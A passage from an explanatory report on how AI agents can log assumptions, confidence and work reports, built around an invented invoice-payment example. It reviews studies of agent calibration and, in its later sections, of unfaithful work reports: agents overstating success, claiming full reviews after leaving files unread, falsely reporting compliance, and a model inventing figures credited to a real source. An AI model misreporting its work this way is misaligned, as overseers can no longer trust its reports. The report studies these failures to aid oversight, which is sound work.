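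Dykstra's paper is conceptual and doesn't test the proposal on a working system. Dykstra also acknowledges that the mechanisms for detecting invalidation and finding the affected claims "remain largely unspecified". Noticing that a new delivery note bears on an assumption from three weeks ago is harder than following links. If the assumption's entry names the check that would settle it, the harness can at least identify which records to watch.

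### Four ways to obtain entries

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before acting | The user's time, and delay | Choices that come up only during the work |
| Require an entry during the run | Extra output, and routine entries that nobody reads | Choices the agent doesn't recognise as choices |
| Ask the agent afterwards | Another model call | Alternatives that the agent considered and no longer has in its context |
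| Have another model read the trace | Another model call, and false alarms to check | Anything that left no mark in the trace |

A developer could require entries during the run by having the harness reject certain calls unless the agent fills in a field for assumptions. In the invoice case, the request for approval would be the best place for this check, because dropping the invoice didn't involve a separate call. An agent could still write "none" every time or list dozens of trivial points. Dykstra recommends recording critical assumptions rather than every background belief, but someone still has to decide which assumptions are critical.

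The procedure in Wu's AssumptionMiner paper gives a model finished code and asks what choices it contains, so the results are evidence about the two retrospective methods. Wu nevertheless presents AssumptionMiner as producing assumptions together with the code. Wu scored each model by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of known assumptions the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when an answer only had to be of the right category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision.

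The wording of the request made a large difference. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, a plain request to list assumptions scored 0.41. A prompt that first had the model name each decision the task didn't require, with a realistic alternative, scored 0.59. Asking the model what it would have asked the user scored 0.37, because the questions tended to be hypothetical and not about choices in the code.

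The models also invented some assumptions, such as a one-hour expiry for login tokens when the code contained none. A false entry like this could send a reviewer looking for a decision that nobody made. The programs averaged about 11 lines, so the scores may well be lower on an agent's run with hundreds of steps.

No single method looks sufficient. For payments, a sensible combination would be to require the agent to list its assumptions when it requests approval and to have a second model read the trace afterwards, since the second model could identify assumptions the agent didn't list.

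### Experiments with clarifying questions

Asking the user is the most tested of these methods. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The agents received the full report, a shortened version, or the shortened version and a simulated user who knew the full report. Requiring the agents to ask this user questions raised their success by up to 74% over the shortened version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then performed 89% as well as it did with the full report.

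The models generally didn't ask questions unless instructed to. Some of the gain may also have come from extra help, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing and the agents could ask about that too.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that agents could already do and made 285 incomplete versions by removing one or two pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. They then ran agents on each version to see whether the missing information mattered. On 100 tasks that involved using tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete versions, compared with 100% of the originals. Its success rate on the incomplete versions rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions.

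Asking more often did not necessarily help more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on these tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of trials and Sonnet in 73%. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 incomplete programming tasks, reports that extra questions can bring irrelevant material into the agent's context and cancel out the benefit of the answers.

Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could be worse than deleting it. Agents often guessed confidently at what the phrase meant, whereas a deletion may have made the gap easier to notice. "Pay the overdue invoices" has the same weakness, because it reads like a complete instruction.

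Timing matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, stopped agents from asking and supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in the run. They used 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. These are the success rates (at least one success in three attempts) on the tool-use tasks:

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | In the original request |
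|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input, such as which file to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An agent that learns the goal early in a run does almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it 70% of the way through doesn't help. Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs can come as late as about halfway through. The table supports this only weakly, because supplying the input at 30% already gives a success rate only 0.03 higher than never supplying it. The groups were also small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

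Their results on code repair contradict the stronger claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Telling the agent about a missing constraint at 90% of the run still gave 0.68, compared with 0.56 when the agent was never told.

In another 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through, much too late to ask about a missing goal. Newer models probably have different rates.

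All these experiments make asking the user look better than it would be in practice, because the simulated users had the missing information and supplied it without delay or effort. A real manager might be in a meeting, or might not know whether there had been one delivery or two.

### When to ask and when to log

A simple rule is to interrupt the user when the expected loss from a wrong assumption is greater than the cost of the interruption:

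Ask if p × L > Q.

Here p is the probability that the assumption is wrong, Q is the loss from the interruption, including any delay, and L is the loss if the agent goes ahead and the assumption proves false. L consists of what it takes to find and undo the mistake plus any harm that can't be undone, so it depends on how reversible the action is. The rule assumes that the user would answer correctly.

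For the duplicate invoices, p is 10%, going by the agent's own figure. Suppose that tracing and fixing the error takes €80 of staff time and the supplier charges €120 for late payment, so L is €200. The €4,800 doesn't count towards the loss, because the firm owes it anyway. If a question takes €5 of the manager's time, the comparison with two other assumptions looks like this:

| Assumption | p | L | p × L | Q | Decision |
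|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two invoices are duplicates | 10% | €200 | €20 | €5 | Ask |
| The payment reference should start with the invoice number | 30% | €2 | €0.60 | €5 | Log |
| A supplier's new bank details, sent by email, are genuine | 1% | €4,800 | €48 | €5 | Ask |

The agent should have asked about the duplicates, even though it was 90% sure. It would have needed to be at least 97.5% sure to go ahead, since €5 is 2.5% of €200. A single confidence threshold for all actions would be a mistake, because the agent is surest about the bank details, but if they are fraudulent the firm may never recover the money.

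Two changes would make the rule more useful. The agent should look for a quick check before it asks anyone, and in this case reading two delivery notes would have taken almost no effort. It should also add its questions to interruptions that will happen anyway. The manager was already reading a request for approval, so one more line about invoice 2292 would have taken a few seconds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), two interview participants wanted an agent's questions grouped into one interruption.

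Logging an assumption can be worthwhile even when asking about it isn't, because the entry reduces L. If the entry about duplicates cut the cost of staff time from €80 to €20, it would save an expected €6 and take only a few lines of text.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extends the same reasoning to tasks with many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A user who checks only at the end will find an error in about four runs out of ten, and then has to trace it and wait for the agent to redo everything after it. Their model gives each step a probability of success, adds up the expected time for confirming, diagnosing and redoing, and picks the checkpoints that minimise the total.

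In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents with planted errors. The schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The model accounts only for time and assumes the agent can fix any error by redoing the work, so it doesn't cover a payment that can't be recovered. It also assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is right, which the manager could not do from a summary.

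Developers often set the threshold with a sentence in the agent's instructions. Pu and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.5 over 300 trials. When the instructions described the user as a supervisor waiting to answer questions, the agent asked 266 questions and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and its score rose by 16.7 points. The instruction changed how often the agent asked, but it did not let developers set the threshold according to how serious an error would be.

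### Choices the agent never noticed

An agent can list only what it recognizes as a choice, which limits every method that relies on the agent to record its own assumptions. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to carry over an old program's rules to a new version. It handled the rules written as explicit checks but missed several that took other forms. One missed rule removed energy from a list of consumption types when an optional setting was on. Another prevented users from deleting certain codes, which the program loaded from its database at startup. If the agent never noticed these rules, it couldn't have recorded the assumption that they didn't matter.

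A short list of assumptions may mean that the agent made few assumptions or that it failed to notice many of them, and a reviewer can't tell which from the list. Users don't reliably catch the assumptions an agent misses. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, an agent priced aquarium tickets on the assumption that the user lived outside Washington state. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one of them because the agent raised it.

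It is also hard to measure how much a list of assumptions leaves out. Wu's scores depend on a reference list that GPT-4o drew up. Two developers reviewed 111 of its entries and agreed that 110 were valid, but their review couldn't show what was missing. Failing to find an assumption that GPT-4o also overlooked doesn't lower a model's score, so the true share of assumptions found is probably lower than reported.

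A firm can partly measure how completely an agent records its assumptions by planting traps in test runs, such as two genuine invoices for the same amount that the agent might assume are duplicates, and counting how many of these assumptions it lists. The measure is partial because it covers only the traps someone thought of.

Ordinary code can also compare the agent's inputs with its outputs. If twelve invoices go in and eleven come out, the harness can hold the approval request until the agent accounts for the missing one. This check would have caught the omission of invoice 2292 even if the agent hadn't treated dropping it as a decision. It wouldn't have caught a payment to the wrong account, because the number of invoices would still have matched.

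## Recording how sure the agent was

The entry for the duplicate invoices gave the agent's confidence as 90%, and the rule for when to ask the manager depends on that figure. If only 70% of the claims this agent rates at 90% are true, the expected loss from dropping invoice 2292 is €60, three times what the agent would have calculated. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the 90% referred to and how often the agent has been right when it gave similar ratings.

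### Sure of what?

Suppose the log contained only "confidence: 90%". A reviewer could attach that figure to any of four claims.

| Uncertainty about | Claim in the invoice case | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Invoices 2291 and 2292 are the same bill | Reading the delivery notes |
| The user's intent | The manager wants duplicates dropped without notice | Asking the manager |
| An action's consequences | Leaving out invoice 2292 will cost the firm nothing | Reading the supplier's terms |
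| Overall success | The run will pay every overdue invoice | Comparing the payments with the suppliers' statements |

The agent might have been 90% sure that the invoices were duplicates but only 50% sure that the manager would want one dropped without notice. Averaging these to 70% would not help the reviewer, who could settle the first question by checking the delivery notes but the second only by asking the manager.

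Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or chance in the task, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent should ask the user when the task is ambiguous and search when it lacks knowledge, so a method that merges the two kinds of uncertainty can't show which to do. Tools that return stale or incomplete data add more uncertainty, and an agent that accepts another agent's claim inherits the uncertainty behind it. In the invoice case, the second agent received a payment list with no indication of confidence.

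An agent's confidence in its current action and in the whole task can be wrong in opposite directions during the same run. Lin and colleagues tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and asked them at every step how sure they were of the current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed. Over the last ten steps of a 50-step budget, an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B rated its actions 31 percentage points too low and its chance of finishing the task 42 points too high. Even a reviewer who knew that this agent was badly calibrated would need to know which question it had answered before adjusting the number up or down.

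### Four ways to obtain a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the provider returns these **token probabilities**, the harness can combine them into a score with little extra computation. But the score partly measures how predictable the wording was. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them. The score also doesn't account for errors in what a tool returned, so a model could copy an out-of-date account number into a transfer while giving every token a probability close to 1.

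The harness can instead ask the model to give a number for how sure it is. This **stated confidence** works with any model and adds about one line of output. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a more careful version that asks five times before the task starts and averages the answers. But models often give much the same number whatever the task. Hathidara (2026) found in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a small agent, set to choose its most likely output, gave exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test.

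Tools can distort stated confidence too. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model with and without tools, on questions it got wrong either way. Its average confidence in wrong answers to one set of general-knowledge questions rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with a search tool. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 87% after training with a tool for running code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy search results and the definite feedback that code gives. They tested search only on general knowledge and code only on mathematics, though, so the subject may explain some of the difference. A payment agent that looks up invoices is closer to the search case, and finding two similar records could raise its confidence even when its answer is wrong.

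A third method is to measure **agreement across repeated samples**. If the harness prompts the model ten times about whether the invoices are duplicates and nine answers are yes, the score is 0.9. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it multiplies the compute required, and the harness has to group differently worded answers by meaning. All ten samples could also repeat the same mistake if none of them included the delivery notes. The method is harder to apply to actions, because the harness can't send a transfer ten times, and whether two different actions count as the same depends on their effects.

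Finally, developers can train a **separate predictor** on past runs with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes one that uses features of the whole run, such as how token-level confidence changes between steps. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the model's internal representations, the values it computes between reading its input and writing its output. Developers can read these values only if they can run the model themselves.

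Both papers use AUROC to measure how well a score separates successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the predictor in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* reached 0.84 on database tasks and about 0.7 on command-line and Python tasks, compared with 0.70 and 0.51 for token probabilities. With another model, it did worse on command-line tasks than the predictor based on features of the run (0.65 against 0.70). The main obstacle is getting training data, because every example is a complete agent run that somebody has paid for and checked.

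A log should record each confidence score alongside the method that produced it, because 0.9 calculated from ten samples and 0.9 stated by the model are different measurements.

### Scoring the numbers

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so 90% of the claims it makes with 0.9 confidence should be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the agent is from this. Claims are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of true claims, weighted by the number of claims in the bin.

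The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. Suppose an agent logs ten claims at 0.9 and seven prove true:

- The calibration gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.
- Each true claim scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- The mean Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25.

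If the agent had reported 0.7 each time, the gap would be zero and the Brier score would be (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21.

No other constant answer would have scored better. If claims are true with probability q and the agent says p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses this property to discourage misreporting, because the score is lowest when p equals q. In the example, q(1 − q) is 0.21 and the agent's exaggeration adds 0.2², or 0.04.

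A low calibration error can be misleading on its own. An agent that succeeds on 22% of its tasks could say "22%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its numbers to decide which tasks to check. In one test in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, rescaled token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing at telling successes from failures. A firm should look at all three measures.

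### Why step confidences don't multiply

The earlier figure of about 60% for ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, comes from multiplying those chances together. This works only if the steps are independent, and an agent's steps rarely are, because each one builds on earlier results.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

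p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.9025 when their outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.95 when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). The range widens with more steps. If ten steps all depend on the same supplier database, they might succeed or fail together, and the run would succeed 95% of the time. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, at least one would fail in half of all runs. Ten entries of 0.95 are therefore consistent with any success rate from 50% to 95%.

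On ALFWorld, where Lin and colleagues could check every step, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent got all 20 right in 62% of runs. Multiplying stated confidences also compounds small exaggerations. In a test with chains of four questions, overconfidence at individual steps affected the error about ten times as much as dependence between steps did.

The product also counts any wrong step as fatal, while real agents can sometimes recover. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the agent got back to as close to its goal as before about six times in ten, but it completed the task only about one time in ten, mostly because it had used up its step budget undoing the error.

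*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another approach, which takes the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence for the whole run. For ten steps at 0.95 each, this gives 0.95, which is right only if the steps all fail together. It is safer to log a separate forecast for the whole run and score it against the outcome.

### A usable confidence entry

A confidence entry attaches a probability to a claim that someone can later mark true or false. The agent's claim about the invoices might look like this:

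| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Invoices 2291 and 2292 are for the same delivery |
| Type | Fact |
| Probability and method | 0.90, stated by the model |
| Time | 10:31:15, run 318, before the request for approval |
| Evidence available | Same supplier and amount. Delivery notes not opened |
| How to resolve it | Compare the delivery note numbers |
| Outcome | False, marked by an accountant three weeks later |

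"The payment list looks right" is too vague to use as a claim, because two accountants could disagree about whether it had come true. The harness should also prevent later changes to the recorded probability. If the agent reads the delivery notes and lowers its probability to 5%, the new figure should go in a new entry, so a reviewer can see what the agent believed when it asked for approval. The evidence field helps the reviewer distinguish poor judgement from missing information. In this example, the agent could have opened the delivery notes but didn't.

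A single entry is weak evidence about the agent's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated agent should be wrong on one in ten claims it records at 0.9, and the one about duplicate invoices could have been among them. Ten entries are still weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated agent would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. With 100 independent claims, the chance of 70 or fewer being true would be less than one in a million. However, claims from the same run are often right or wrong for the same reason, so a hundred entries from five runs are much weaker evidence than a hundred from separate runs.

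Once a firm has enough entries, it should group them by type of task. In this invented example, all the claims were at 0.9:

| Task | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate invoices | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Reading due dates | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Both | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The agent looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident about duplicates and underconfident about dates. An overall figure can also hide opposite errors at different stages of a run. When Lin and colleagues had an older Qwen model answer questions by searching documents, its forecast of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Applying a single correction to all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Firms should also separate entries by version, since a new model or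 new instructions can make the old figures obsolete.

The way a firm resolves its entries can bias the result. Suppliers complain when an invoice is wrongly marked as a duplicate and left unpaid, but they don't write to confirm that a marking was correct. If the accountant records outcomes only after complaints, nearly every resolved entry will be false and the agent will look much worse than it is. Checking a random sample of entries would avoid this.

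### How well agents predict their own success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably, and could predict to some extent which questions they would get right. Later measurements on agents have mostly been less encouraging.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 real software bugs to fix and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

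In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had another copy of the same model estimate the chance of success on each of 100 harder programming tasks, before the work began and again after seeing the finished code. In a third condition, they told it to look for bugs in the finished code before answering. The last three columns show how far the average estimate exceeded the true success rate, in percentage points.

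| Model | True success rate | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell good work from bad. For all three, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than after it, though the differences were within the margin of error. Looking for bugs made the models less overconfident, but GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad code about equally. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for failed work, which would be more useful, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm this. The bug search reduced GPT's calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30, while a simple rescaling of its original estimates reduced it to 0.01.

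The studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a run. Kaddour and colleagues found that it fell in 97% of Claude's runs, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw it rise with earlier Claude models. The difference may come from the prompts, because Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to consider signs of confusion. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tested agents on long tasks, average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Falling confidence isn't necessarily a sign that a run will fail, since Kaddour and colleagues found that it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

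Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a formula based only on how many steps the agent had taken. On ALFWorld, the formula separated successful from failed runs much better (for the Qwen agent, an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53), because long runs tend to fail. For an agent based on Llama 3.1, stated confidence scored 0.29, meaning that higher confidence went with failure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on short question-answering tasks, stated confidence did better than the formula. Any firm that logs step numbers can easily make this comparison, and should do so before relying on stated confidence.

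More capable models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of these questions correctly than the older Qwen model (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as high. In *rTaste* (2026), recent agents designed research experiments and forecast the results. Their forecasts were better than one based only on how often such results occurred, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240 (lower is better). GPT-6 Astra was overconfident, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident. But a model that had read only the starting paper and the agents' registered plans forecast about equally well, so the agents' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

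The results were worse for financial forecasts. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to predict stock returns and gave the chance that each would beat a simple historical average on later data. For the models that three commercial agents endorsed, the stated chances averaged 59%, 69% and 66%, but only 41%, 48% and 35% of those models succeeded. The probability added almost nothing to the agent's yes-or-no verdict, so it would give a reviewer a false impression of precision.

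Overconfidence also affects what agents do. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that earned $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to do each one. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

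Training can make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate. Hathidara rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for forecasts that matched the final outcome, which cut its ECE on ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning to give low estimates on tasks it usually failed. It also got better at predicting from the first step which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A payment agent trained this way might learn to give low estimates on duplicates in general but still not detect when it had misjudged a particular pair.

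### What people do with the number

Showing people an agent's confidence can change their judgement without improving it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. Their average confidence was about 5.9 when the system was very certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. Their confidence depended less on whether the advice was correct, and adding an explanation didn't change it.

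*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. In one, hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. In another, showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. A message that the agent was 90% sure would likewise have been little help to the manager, who didn't know how many deliveries there had been, and it might have made the manager more comfortable approving the list.

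A badly calibrated confidence number can still be informative to someone who knows its history. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which, under one condition, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. An ideal observer who knew this pattern could still have judged correctly 97% of the time whether the AI was right. The manager couldn't learn such a pattern from one approval request, but the harness could supply it from past entries. It might show "the agent is 90% sure; similar claims have been true 80% of the time; delivery notes not opened", with a link to the notes.

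## When the agent's report contradicts the record

In its closing message, the first agent told the manager that it had paid all overdue invoices, without giving a probability. The trace contained enough evidence to show that it hadn't. The message was an unfaithful work report, meaning one with a claim about the work that the trace contradicts or doesn't support. Claims about what an agent did, tested, found or left unfinished are easier to check than its reasons for a decision, because the harness can record a transfer but not what led the model to choose it.

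### Contradicted and unsupported claims

Suppose the run began with twelve overdue invoices and the agent wrote a longer message. A reviewer could check each claim in the message against the trace.

| Claim | What the trace contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank accepted eleven transfers" | Eleven acceptances from the bank | Supported |
| "I have paid all overdue invoices" | Twelve overdue invoices, eleven transfers | Contradicted |
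| "I checked the delivery notes" | A full list of the files the agent opened, with no delivery notes | Contradicted |
| "The suppliers have their money" | The bank's acceptances, but nothing from the suppliers | Unsupported |

An unsupported claim may still be true, and the suppliers probably were paid. If the agent could open files without the harness recording it, the absence of delivery notes from the list would prove little, and the reviewer should leave that claim unresolved.

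In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) count a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. They don't require the agent to have explicitly checked every claim. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The agent never looked for the file, but they accepted the claim because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

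### What agents misreport

Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions that developers chose to log and publish. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims, and the records were good enough to classify 339 of them.

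| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after sending the finished code to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Fourteen pending tasks, when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component for a silent player without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check on the previous version |

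The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

Overstated success took three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent reported that something was complete when a required part was missing, as in the invoice case. In 71, it promised behaviour that the code didn't provide under some condition. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real service, saw the plug-in start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try.

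The agents had often done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it sent the code to the wrong place. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have found nothing wrong.

Misattributed evidence was the rarest category but can be the most misleading. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that couldn't find some earnings figures for a California county, so it invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source.

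Correcting a false claim takes time. In the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues could follow to the end, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages (median 3), and the agents spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running tools (median 5.57). These figures include finishing or repairing the work, so the misreporting didn't cause all of the extra messages and time. They exclude the time users spent reading and thinking. About 40% of the users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, though the broken software may have annoyed users as much as the false report did.

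### How often reports are wrong

Each of these cases required a user who noticed the problem and an agent that admitted it, so they can't show how common unfaithful reports are. To estimate this, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 that were definitely work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

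The 37.24% includes unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, so the share of reports with a demonstrably false claim may be lower. But Yang and colleagues didn't count claims they couldn't resolve and kept the reports containing them in the total, which lowers the figure. The sessions come from early adopters working on public projects, and Yang and colleagues don't present the figure as an estimate for all coding agents.

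Inaccurate self-reporting doesn't seem to be disappearing. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions and found that the overall rate of problems fell over time, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those that remained. They could count only the problems that developers objected to, so they would have missed any false report that a developer believed.

### Work left unfinished

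Controlled tests avoid this dependence on users. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers hid defects in some of the files and also asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

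The transcript shows which files an agent read. Smyth and colleagues used a generous standard, under which a single line from a file was enough to count. Even so, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although all the files would have fitted into the models' context. This is how the agents reported their work:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
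|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed a file and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed a file and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed a file and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

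In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents. Requiring it led agents to cover more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. An agent that passes on a subagent's work has to describe something it didn't do. The first agent in the invoice case was in the same position when it told the manager the payments were complete.

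Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected the comparison between models.

Agents' admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions. All nine reports that the record did not support claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Twenty-one reports is a small sample, but reviewers have reason to spend more time on reports of success.

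Models also differ in what they report after breaking a rule. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of 10. Self-reports were least useful for the six models that broke the most rules, which each disclosed 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 sampled violations. The other six each disclosed most of theirs.

### What a summary leaves out

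A report can be accurate and still omit most of the run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, actions and final reports in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, with 355,942 tool calls in total. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. In one test of how much a reader could infer, a model saw only the report and had to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. Its lists matched the log poorly, with an average F1 of 0.20.

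Agents also abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the final report then followed the plan or the actions. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types and calculated

C(R, P) − C(R, L),

where C(R, X) is the share of the report's steps that also appear in X in the same order. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened. Suppose an agent plans to read the invoices, write a payment list and run a check on the total. It skips the check but reports all three steps. All of the report's steps appear in the plan and two-thirds appear in the log, so the result is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

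The result was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and the median was zero. Reports therefore didn't generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the closer its report tended to be to the plan (rank correlation 0.55). In the invoice case, the agent planned to pay every overdue invoice and reported that it had done so.

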